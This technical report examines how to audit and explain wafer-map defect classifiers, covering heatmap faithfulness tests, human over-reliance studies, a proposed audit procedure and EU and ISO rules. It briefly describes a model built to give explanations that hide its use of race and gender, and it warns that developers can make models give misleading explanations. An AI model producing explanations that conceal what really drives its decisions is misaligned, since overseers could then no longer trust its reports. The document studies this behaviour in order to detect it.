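The reported totals don't include a penalty for pairs that lack the right label, which was the case for about 32 of the 669. If each of those cost 10, like any other wrong label, the saving would shrink to about 8%. If engineers also chose the wrong label in about 3% of the remaining pairs, the saving would disappear. This calculation is pessimistic, since an engineer might notice that neither label fits, but the saving still depends on how people use the pairs. No engineers took part in the study, and Chu and Chung acknowledge that their costs are assumptions.

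Chu and Chung point out that a pair of labels is as useful as a single label if both lead to the same action. However, their table measures similarity of shape, not cause, which matters for pairs such as Edge-Loc and Scratch. A factory could add the causes of its own defects to the table, so that the system treats a pair as harmless only when both labels lead to the same inspection.

The 0.95 threshold also assumes that the confidence means what it appears to mean, which may require a correction such as temperature scaling.

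### Factory workers with heatmaps

The most relevant evidence that heatmaps can improve decisions comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers in an electronics factory judged from images whether products had defects. One group saw only an AI system's assessment, and another also saw a heatmap. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and faultless products that workers judged correctly.

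| Experiment | Assessments | Gain from adding heatmaps | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, electronic products | 9,600 | 7.7 points | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 5,650 | 4.7 points | 1.1 to 8.3 |

Both groups in each experiment had AI support, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap. The participants did tasks from their own line of work, which is uncommon in this kind of research.

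The gain may not carry over to wafer maps, because part of it probably comes from help with searching. A small defect on a circuit board is easy to overlook, and a bright spot shows the worker where to look. A wafer map already marks every failed die, so the engineer is left with the harder task of classifying the pattern. Highlighting six failures along the rim doesn't show whether they are an Edge-Loc or a Scratch.

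A heatmap can also help workers find defects without being faithful to the classifier's reasoning. If a separate program had found the defects and drawn the bright spots, workers might have benefited just as much, even though the image would have contained no information about the classifier. The experiment is therefore better evidence that heatmaps help with inspection than that they can be used to check the classifier's reasons.

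*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes an earlier field experiment at a manufacturer of high-power semiconductors. The researchers trained a model to predict yield from production parameters and used SHAP explanations to rank the processes by their influence. The ranking guided the choice of improvements for one transistor chip. When the factory tried them, yield loss was 21.7% lower than the average in the earlier data. With the same relative reduction, a 10% loss would fall to 7.8%.

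Here the inputs were production parameters, so the explanation showed engineers where to look, which is what the process engineers at Infineon asked for. The factory also tested the suggested changes on real production before trusting them. But no second team chose improvements without SHAP, so the 21.7% is the result of the whole project, and the explanations' share of it is unknown.

### Doctors with a biased model

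Explanations matter most when the classifier is wrong, but the evidence in that case is less encouraging. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help people notice when a model relies on a shortcut. The researchers asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

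| AI support | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased predictions was far larger than the benefit from the standard ones. With heatmaps, the harm was about 2 points smaller, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made no difference.

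This finding suggests that engineers may not spot a layout shortcut by looking at heatmaps. An engineer would have to notice a bright corner, realise that it refers to the layout and then overrule the label. But the clinicians were diagnosing written cases in an online survey, and engineers who use the same classifier every day might learn how it typically behaves, or they might stop looking at the heatmaps.

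### Accepting a wrong answer

Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had participants judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve accuracy beyond what people achieved when they saw only the answer and its confidence. For a wafer-map classifier, this suggests comparing any heatmap with a confidence score before adopting the heatmap.

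*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a study of nearly 1,000 participants, who were shown explanations of image classifiers, including Grad-CAM. People tended to believe a prediction that came with an explanation, even when it was wrong. They also struggled to pick out the correct prediction when shown explanations for several classes. Engineers face a similar task when choosing between Edge-Loc and Scratch, where the heatmaps for both labels may highlight the same dies.

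An unfaithful explanation can hide a problem completely. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's predictions but mentioned only acceptable factors. Participants who saw these explanations were much more willing to trust the model than participants who saw that it used race and gender. The same effect can occur unintentionally with wafer maps. If Integrated Gradients used an all-passing wafer as its baseline, a classifier that relies on the layout would appear to rely on the defect.

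Faithful explanations don't remove the risk either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed people a simple model that estimated apartment prices. Those who could see exactly how it worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because of information overload. The same could happen with readable rules for wafer maps if engineers check the arithmetic without looking at the wafer.

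### When can an engineer check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. This fits most of the results above. A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect, but a clinician who sees a highlighted area of an X-ray still has to make the diagnosis.

By this standard, an engineer may get more from the definition of a pattern than from a heatmap. To check an Edge-Loc label, the engineer can look at the map and see whether the failures follow the rim. A second candidate label also helps, because the engineer then knows which two patterns to distinguish. Neither helps to verify the cause, which requires the process history or an inspection of the machine.

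The way a factory presents the label matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, for example by asking them to decide first. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but people liked the most effective designs least. Asking engineers to name every pattern before seeing its label would also lose much of the time the classifier saves, so it would be more practical to ask only about the maps that a system like Chu and Chung's marks as ambiguous.

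A direct test would show engineers real wafer maps with the label either alone or accompanied by a confidence score, a second candidate or a heatmap, chosen at random. It should measure whether they choose the right machine to inspect and how long they take. The researchers would have to add extra maps with wrong labels, because at 99.75% accuracy, a set of 200 automatically labelled maps would contain no errors about 60% of the time and would rarely show whether engineers could catch one.

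## How would a factory audit a classifier before release?

An audit would check the data and the classifier first, then the heatmaps, and end with a list of permitted uses. Jia and colleagues published a workflow for the part on explanations. The procedure below adds steps to theirs, so it is a proposal, not an established standard. None of the sources cited here describes a factory running such an audit, although some factories may do so privately.

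In the table, "published" means that the step is in their workflow, and "added" means that it isn't.

| Step | Failure it can detect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the heatmap is for | A test that answers the wrong question | Published |
| 2. Check the data | Scores inflated by duplicates or shared lots | Added |
| 3. Measure accuracy and calibration for each pattern | A weak pattern hidden by an average, or misleading confidence | Accuracy published, calibration added |
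| 4. Shuffle the failures | Labels that depend on the layout or the number of failures | Added |
| 5. Choose an explainer that fits the network | A heatmap that is too coarse or blank | Published |
| 6. Delete and insert pixels in the heatmap's order | A heatmap that misses what drives the label | Published |
| 7. Run controls | A good score that has little to do with the network | Partly published |
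| 8. Diagnose failures | Software errors and unsuitable settings | Published |
| 9. Decide how the heatmap may be used | Claims that go beyond the evidence | Published |
| 10. Run the classifier alongside experts | Problems that appear only in current production | Added |

### Steps before the heatmap

It helps to write the purpose as a claim that a test could disprove. For a heatmap next to each label, the claim might be that the classifier's confidence would have fallen by at least half if the highlighted dies had passed. A factory that wants to automatically reinspect the highlighted region instead needs a claim about whether that region contains the defect. The auditor should also set the pass marks at this point, because it is tempting to relax them after seeing the results.

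For the data check, a program can group maps that come from the same lot or are identical, as Tolani did. If the original split put members of one group on both sides, the developer has to split the data again and retrain. Tolani also found that the recorded number of dies matched the number of cells coded as pass or fail on every map in WM-811K. A mismatch in a factory's data would suggest that the software had lost or added dies. Because wafers from one lot are not independent, Tolani calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole groups.

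The accuracy report should give precision, recall and the number of test maps for each pattern. If a classifier correctly labels all 22 Near-full maps in its test set, its true error rate on that pattern could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. When the classifier's label differs from the test set's, an expert should relabel the map without seeing either one, because Chu and Chung argue that some apparent errors come from ambiguity between the classes.

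Calibration has to come before the deletion tests because temperature scaling changes the confidences used to calculate Deletion AUC. If the developer rescaled the confidences after the audit, the reported scores would no longer describe the released classifier.

Next, the auditor shuffles the failures on the test maps and runs the finished classifier on them to see which labels stay the same. Tolani derived the random seed for each map partly from the map's contents, so the same map always received the same shuffle. An auditor could do the same to make the results reproducible, and use several seeds per map to make them less dependent on chance. If many Scratch labels remain after shuffling, the classifier is relying on the wrong evidence, and a better heatmap won't fix that.

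### Choosing and testing the explainer

Jia and colleagues recommend Attention Rollout for networks with a class token and Grad-CAM for those that keep a spatial grid. This rule is only a starting point, since Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on two networks where the rule called for it. The auditor should also record the layer and its grid size.

For the deletion and insertion tests, the main fill should change whole dies to passes. The auditor should also run the tests with a second fill to see whether the result depends on that choice. The auditor then compares the heatmap with a random order and with RISE on the same maps, separately for each defect pattern.

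The auditor can also average the heatmaps of all the test wafers and use this single image to rank the pixels on every wafer, which takes almost no extra work. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images, warns that readers can't tell from a few example maps whether a heatmap is informative or only reflects a fixed preference for one area. If the average image scores as well as the individual heatmaps, the individual heatmaps contain no useful information about their particular wafers. This test would probably have exposed the nearly fixed blobs that Jia and colleagues found.

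### Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap should change when the network loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers and recalculated the heatmap, then repeated this for each earlier layer, back to the input. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

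When the network's weights were randomized, Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, as they should. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps even when every weight was random. Those heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a photograph without using a classifier.

With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the bird in the photograph remained visible. The input's shape shows through because pixels that match the baseline score zero, whatever the weights are. If the baseline is an all-passing wafer, an auditor should therefore compare the signed scores on the failed dies alone, since the zeros everywhere else would make the two heatmaps look alike.

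More recently, *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, ran the test on 40 images. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation between heatmaps from before and after randomization was 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomized and 0.18 when the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 when both the final classifier and the last block of features were randomized. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad heatmap.

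The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested explainers for a vision transformer on medical images. After full randomisation, one type of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests little change, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. RISE had the same problem, with a cosine near 1. For example, if two pixels' RISE scores changed from 0.92 and 0.71 to 0.71 and 0.92, their ranking would reverse, but the cosine would still be 0.97. An auditor should therefore use rank correlation and the overlap of the top-ranked dies.

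Even with a good measure, the test can't rank explainers. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that heatmaps of random noise get excellent scores, because one set of noise doesn't resemble the next. They also give two reasons why a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay partly the same. First, if the early layers ignore a location, random weights in the later layers can't make it matter. Second, in a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry information past the randomised part, so the output may change little. Randomising every layer removes the first reason, which makes it the most informative version for an audit.

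*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends running the randomisation test several times, in case two heatmaps are similar by chance. The test also has to use wafer maps, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. That study made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct heatmap was known in advance. A factory could put a scratch and an edge cluster on the same wafer map, train one network to detect the scratch and another the cluster, and check that their heatmaps differ.

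*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The heatmaps of Jia and colleagues suggest how a useless heatmap could pass. Their two convolutional networks produced blobs in different corners, so the blob's position evidently depends on the weights. New random weights might well move the blob, and the heatmap would then pass even though it never responded to the wafer.

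### Removing pixels and retraining

The second control addresses a weakness of deletion tests, which is that confidence may fall only because the altered map looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network on altered images so that they are no longer strange. The test, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

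1. Calculate a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means that the heatmap removed more useful information.

The researchers trained five networks for every explainer and share of pixels replaced, because results vary between runs. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ordinary photographs, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%. A retrained network reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images. Under this test, Integrated Gradients and two other common explainers did no better than ranking the pixels at random.

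However, the retrained network is not the one the factory wants to release. It can learn to use evidence that the original did not use, so the test measures which parts of the data contain information about the label, and the audited classifier may not use those parts.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that smoothing heatmaps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though smoothing can't add information about the network. Removing solid areas produces better scores. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random and 28% when a random rectangle of the same total area was removed, although neither choice used the network. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its heatmaps are already coarse.

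Wafer maps make the problem worse. A program that ignores the classifier and marks every failed die as important can get an excellent or a terrible score, depending on how the test removes those dies. If the test changes them to passes, the retrained network has only the layout to learn from, so its accuracy falls about as far as it can and the program gets an excellent score. If the test changes them to background, the new network can infer the label from the shape of the holes, and the program gets a terrible score. Retraining is useful for studying a dataset, but a release decision shouldn't depend on it.

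### A worked audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory wants to show engineers a convolutional network's label and confidence, with a Grad-CAM heatmap to explain the label. The heatmap passes if its Deletion AUC is 0.30 or lower.

The auditor finds duplicate maps on both sides of the train-test split. After the duplicates are grouped on the same side and the classifier is retrained, macro-F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.91, which is still high. The lowest recall is 0.82, on Scratch, and the confidences are well calibrated for every pattern. When the auditor shuffles the die results across each wafer, only 2% of Edge-Loc and Scratch maps keep their predicted label. But when the auditor changes every failure to a pass, 30% of the Edge-Ring maps from one product keep theirs, so the classifier is relying on that product's layout.

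The auditor then runs the deletion tests on 198 maps:

| Order of removal | Deletion AUC, dies changed to passes | Deletion AUC, dies changed to background |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Average Grad-CAM heatmap | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.19 | 0.11 |

With the first fill, the difference between Grad-CAM and the random order is 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04, so the heatmap fails. RISE succeeds even with a fill that it doesn't use itself, so there are decisive dies that Grad-CAM is missing. Randomising the weights changes the Grad-CAM heatmaps completely, so they would have passed if that had been the only control.

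To diagnose the failure, the auditor starts with the software checks that Jia and colleagues carried out. They confirmed that the gradients at the chosen layer weren't zero and came from the class score before softmax, and that the heatmap was for the predicted class. They also tried keeping the negative values. In this example, the auditor finds no software errors. The raw heatmaps, without the wafer map underneath, show the same bright corner every time, and the layer has a 2×2 grid.

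Using an earlier layer with 16×16 cells lowers the Deletion AUC to 0.35. The auditor chose this layer after seeing results on these maps, so that score may be too favorable. On 198 new maps, the score is 0.38, which is better than random but still does not meet the pass mark.

| Proposed use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the label and confidence | Allow for tested products, except Edge-Ring on the product that failed | These results don't depend on the heatmap |
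| Show the Grad-CAM heatmap as the reason for the label | Refuse | It missed the pass mark |
| Reinspect the highlighted region automatically | Refuse | Nothing shows that the region contains the defect |
| Use RISE to investigate disputed labels | Allow | It found decisive dies with both fills |
| Use any of the heatmaps to choose a machine | Refuse | They rank dies, not machines |

Jia and colleagues are more permissive. They suggest using the native explainer for fast qualitative review, and they accept accurate convolutional networks as long as faithfulness scores accompany the heatmaps. That seems too generous for a heatmap like the original one here, which it is simpler to leave off the screen. An engineer can't interpret a score of 0.50 without knowing that a random order gets 0.49, and knowing that removes any reason to look at the heatmap.

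### Running alongside experts

Engineers don't act on the classifier's labels during the trial. The experts need to review a random sample of the maps it labels "none" as well as the maps it labels defective, because otherwise they would not find the defects it missed.

The length of the trial should depend on how many cases of each defect pattern appear, not on a fixed number of days. At the rates among the labelled maps in WM-811K, 10,000 wafers would include about 32 Donut maps and 9 Near-full maps. If a pattern hasn't appeared often enough by the end, the factory can release the classifier for the other patterns and keep sending suspected cases of that pattern to an expert.

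### What the audit costs

RISE accounts for most of the computing in a basic audit. Using 4,000 masks for each of 198 maps takes 792,000 model runs. At 0.285 milliseconds per run, the speed Lee and colleagues measured for their larger network, this takes less than four minutes. One deletion test with 20 steps per map needs only 3,960 runs. Repeating RISE on five randomised copies of the network adds 3.96 million runs, or about 19 minutes.

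ROAR takes much more computation. Removing five different shares of pixels, with five training runs for each, means training 25 networks per explainer. ROAR also needs a heatmap for every map in the training and test sets. With RISE, producing heatmaps for all 172,950 labelled maps in WM-811K would require 692 million classifier runs, or about 55 hours, before retraining begins.

For most factories, the experts' time will probably matter more than the computing. If two experts each label 2,000 maps at 30 seconds per map, the trial takes about 33 hours of their combined time.

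### When to repeat it

An audit applies to one trained network, one explainer and the products in the test. The triggers below are part of the proposal and don't come from a published standard.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New layout | Accuracy, shuffles and deletion tests on maps with that layout |
| New product with a familiar layout | Accuracy, calibration and a trial alongside experts |
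| New or modified tool | The same, because the tool may produce unfamiliar patterns |
| Retrained network | Every step, although the data check can be brief if the data are the same |
| New explainer or a different layer | Steps 5 to 9 |
| New software for preparing maps | Run old maps through both versions and compare the labels and heatmaps |

A retrained classifier requires a nearly complete audit even if the data and settings stay the same. When Jia and colleagues trained DenseNet121 three times with different random seeds, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.844 to 0.868, and one of their Swin-Tiny runs failed to learn.

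A program can detect a new layout by comparing the die positions on each incoming map with those of audited layouts, and send any map that doesn't match to an expert. Gradual changes in the process are harder to catch. A rise in Edge-Ring labels could mean that a furnace is drifting or that the classifier has begun to make mistakes, so experts should keep labelling a small random sample of maps after release.

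## What assurance does a passed audit give?

A passed audit is evidence that the heatmap identifies the dies the classifier used to assign a label, and that the classifier doesn't depend on the cues the auditor varied. This evidence applies only to the products tested, and it doesn't predict how accurate the classifier will be on new wafers. A theorem also limits what anyone can infer from certain heatmaps alone. As of late 2026, wafer-map classifiers almost certainly fall outside the EU's rules for high-risk AI, and the closest standards offer guidance on explanations but don't set a pass mark.

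### From a wrong label to a weak chip

The electrical test, not the classifier, decides which dies failed, so the most likely harm from a wrong label is lost time. Suppose a drifting furnace ruins 5% of the 518 dies on each wafer, or about 26 per wafer and 650 per lot. If a wrong label sends engineers to the polishing machine while ten more lots go through the furnace, the factory loses about 6,500 dies. A wrong "none" label could lead to larger losses, since nobody would start looking for a fault.

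The danger to customers comes from defective dies that pass the wafer test. *Process Watch*, an article from the inspection-equipment maker KLA, shows a small particle that seemed harmless when it landed on a wafer but, several steps later, had deformed a metal line printed over it. A chip with such a defect might pass the test and then fail in a car under the stresses of driving.

These weak dies are more common near visible failures. Suppose the electrical test catches 99% of faulty dies. Where 5% of the dies on a wafer are faulty, about 0.05% of those that pass are faulty too. Inside a cluster where 60% are faulty, about 1.5% of the passing dies are faulty, nearly 30 times as many. A factory that recognises the cluster therefore has reason to distrust the passing dies around it.

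Carmakers have little tolerance for such escapes, and their suppliers count defective chips in parts per billion. Semiconductor Engineering's *Auto Chipmakers Dig Down To 10ppb* describes a team that added new test patterns for two car chips. Of about 9 million parts, roughly 5 per million, or about 45 chips, failed only the new patterns.

### Checks between the classifier and the customer

Several checks can still stop a weak chip after a wrong label. One is part average testing, which rejects a chip whose measurements are unusual for its group, even if they are within specification. Manufacturers apply it at wafer test and after packaging, according to DigiKey's training course *Automotive Grade Transistors and Discretes*. At wafer test, it includes a geographic check of a die's surroundings and wafer-map stacking, which looks for positions that fail on wafer after wafer.

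| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Part average testing | Passing dies with unusual measurements or many failed neighbours | Weak dies with normal measurements and few failed neighbours |
| Yield limits | Wafers or lots with unusually few good dies | Patterns too small to move the yield much |
| High-voltage stress on the wafer | Weak dies that break under extra voltage | Defects that need heat or time to develop |
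| Final test after packaging | Chips that no longer work | Weak chips that still work |
| Review by an engineer | Wrong labels on the maps the engineer sees | Maps confidently labelled "none" |

According to DigiKey, under the Automotive Electronics Council's AEC-Q002 guideline, a factory scraps wafers or whole lots if their yield falls below limits based on at least the last six lots.

None of the automatic checks needs the classifier's label, so they still run when the label is wrong. This is no longer true if the factory uses the label to decide which passing dies to discard, such as those beside a Scratch. Some networks make that decision directly. The method in *Wafer-View Defect-Pattern-Prominent GDBN Method Using MetaFormer Variant* (Li, Yen and colleagues, 2024) removes isolated failures from the map to make the pattern clearer, then looks for good dies in bad neighbourhoods. An error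 by such a network can send a weak chip straight to the next stage of production.

The later checks also have gaps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Part Average Tests For Auto ICs Not Good Enough* reports that part average testing is sufficient in some cases but not others, with no clear dividing line. According to slides from a NASA workshop, the AEC has no formal acceptance test for wafer lots, and manufacturers do temperature cycling when they qualify a product, not on every lot, so lots with a fault that begins after qualification may never go through that test. One of the Infineon engineers interviewed by Mević and Krivić worried about this kind of undetected error in a system that runs on its own.

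### The assurance argument

A developer with a passed audit might argue as follows:

1. The heatmap is faithful, so it shows what drives the label.
2. It shows acceptable evidence, such as an arc of failures along the rim.
3. Therefore, the classifier will behave well on new wafers.

Faithfulness is an average over the tested maps, and it depends on the fill. Even if an auditor checked 198 heatmaps one by one and found none misleading, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In a factory that tests 1,000 wafers a day, that rate would mean 15 misleading heatmaps a day.

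It is harder to establish whether the classifier relies on acceptable evidence, because a classifier that recognises an arc and one that only counts failed dies can produce the same heatmap. The audit's shuffles can distinguish the two, but only because the auditor considered that the classifier might be counting.

Shuffling can miss other cues. Suppose a worn test probe adds one false failure at the same position on every wafer it tests, and it tested most of the Edge-Ring wafers in the training data. The classifier might learn to rely on that failure. Shuffling would remove this cue along with the ring, so the classifier would stop predicting Edge-Ring and appear sound. A faithful heatmap might expose the shortcut by highlighting that one die, so heatmaps are worth checking as well.

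A classifier can pass an explainability audit, with heatmaps that faithfully show what it relies on, and still fail on new wafers. A new process can produce a defect pattern that fits none of the classifier's classes. If a faulty photolithography mask ruins every fourth die in a regular grid, a nine-class network still has to divide its confidence among its nine labels. It might label the wafer "Random", with a heatmap that faithfully highlights the grid. A classifier can also work well on new wafers while its heatmaps are useless, because the heatmap isn't used to calculate the label.

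A developer whose classifier passes can claim only that, on the tested products, the label disappeared when the auditor destroyed the defect pattern, the label remained after changes that shouldn't matter, and the heatmap identified decisive dies better than a random order did. This claim also assumes that the developer is honest, because a model can be made to give misleading explanations. A factory that buys a classifier should therefore run the tests itself.

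### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can tell from an explainer's scores how a model would respond to a change in one input. They proved that under three conditions, the scores alone can't guarantee anything better than random guessing:

- The explainer is complete and linear. Complete, as before, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
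- The question concerns a limited range around the input's current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The model can have almost any shape outside that range. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

In an invented example, a classifier takes a single measurement, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the wafer's actual value is 1. Because there is only one input, completeness means its Integrated Gradients score must equal the classifier's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

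| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

Models A, B and C have the same score, but a small increase in the measurement leaves A's output unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's. Model D has a score of zero, yet it behaves exactly like B near the measurement's actual value of 1. The score reflects the model's behavior between the baseline and the actual value, but the user wants to know how the model behaves near the actual value.

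The theorem expresses this in terms of two error rates. Sensitivity is the chance of noticing that a model responds to the input when it does, and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that doesn't. For any rule that uses only the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem measures each rule by the models on which it does worst, so the rules might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't exclude this, and they tested it by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets. The image test covered single pixels and small changes,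 however, and an engineer would ask a different question about a cluster of failed dies.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to wafer maps either. Its proof assumes inputs that vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, but a die can only pass or fail. If the baseline is an all-passing wafer, testing what would happen if a failed die had passed means setting that die to its baseline value, which violates the theorem's condition on the baseline.

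A region's attribution can still differ greatly from the effect of changing that region alone. In the earlier example of an arc with two halves, either half was nearly enough for the label. Completeness requires Integrated Gradients to divide the whole 0.84 drop in confidence between them. If the network treats the halves alike, each gets 0.42, although changing one half to passing dies lowers the confidence by only 0.04.

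Grad-CAM, Attention Rollout and RISE aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they could still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues mention RISE among the methods that often do better in experiments but lack a mathematical account of when they are reliable.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. This always works in principle, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. They consider a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and ask whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs detect this over 90% of the time for one input, but ten inputs together require about 20,000 runs.

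Wafer maps are easier because each die has only two possible results. An auditor can try every combination of passes and failures for the six rim dies of the invented map in 2⁶ = 64 runs. Testing twenty dies this way takes about a million runs, or five minutes at 0.285 milliseconds each. Trying every combination for all 518 dies of a common layout is infeasible, so a heatmap is still useful for choosing which dies to try.

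*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) when inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose two neighbouring dies almost always fail together. One training run might produce a network that relies mostly on the left die, while another produces an equally good network that relies on the right one. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two dies tied. An audit of one finished network avoids this problem, but retraining may change the heatmaps.

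### What the other evidence adds

Explanation tests answer different questions from the factory's other sources of evidence:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out maps | How often is the label right on products like these? | New products and patterns |
| Shuffles and new layouts | Does the label depend on the wrong property? | Cues the auditor didn't vary |
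| Deletion tests | Does the heatmap find the decisive dies? | Whether the label is right |
| Monitoring after release | Is the classifier still right on current production? | Errors before anyone notices them |
| Physical confirmation | Did the suspected machine cause the pattern? | Slow, so only for a few cases |

If a classifier labelled all 100 maps in a random sample from a new product correctly, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on that product was below about 3%. No Deletion AUC score can be converted into a similar bound on the error rate.

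Explanation tests are most valuable before an expert has labelled any maps from the new product. Redrawing old patterns on the new product's layout can reveal a shortcut before the first lot arrives, which held-out maps from old products can't do.

Only physical evidence can confirm the cause. Engineers can examine the wafer under a microscope, repair the suspected machine and check whether the pattern disappears from later lots. Price, Sutherland and Rathert describe a screening method that uses defects found by inspection during production to flag dies at higher risk of failing later. The method doesn't depend on the classifier, so it could catch a weak die that passed the electrical test and that the label also missed.

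### The EU AI Act and the GDPR

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, describes two ways a system can fall into that category. It can serve as a safety component of certain regulated products, or it can be used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, hiring or law enforcement.

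Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not include sorting wafer maps. The classifier stays in the factory, so it isn't a component of the chip or of a car that contains the chip. Using it to diagnose faults is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, although this is an interpretation of the categories and not an official ruling. That could change if a factory made the classifier part of a machine's safety system, or if it used the labels to judge individual employees' work, because Annex III covers the monitoring of workers.

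The main EU rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

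The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Mević and Krivić cite it, together with the AI Act, as establishing a right to an explanation. That right, whatever its extent, belongs to people, and a wafer map normally contains no personal data. The GDPR could become relevant if the factory linked scratches to the technician on shift and let software decide the penalty.

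### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the carmakers' standards

The most relevant international document is ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply. It covers evaluation, but a factory can't use it as a pass/fail standard for heatmaps.

A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it affected the system. For the invented map, "the failures follow the rim" justifies the label Edge-Loc even if the classifier recognised only the layout. Both count as explanations under the draft, so a supplier could truthfully call its classifier explainable without having tested faithfulness.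 A factory should therefore require the rationale in its contract.

The car industry's rules focus on the quality system and the finished chip. *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), from the German carmakers' association VDA, summarises what the IATF 16949 standard adds to general quality management: product safety and traceability, error prevention, supplier development, and analysis of how processes can fail. The summary does not mention explanations of individual AI decisions.

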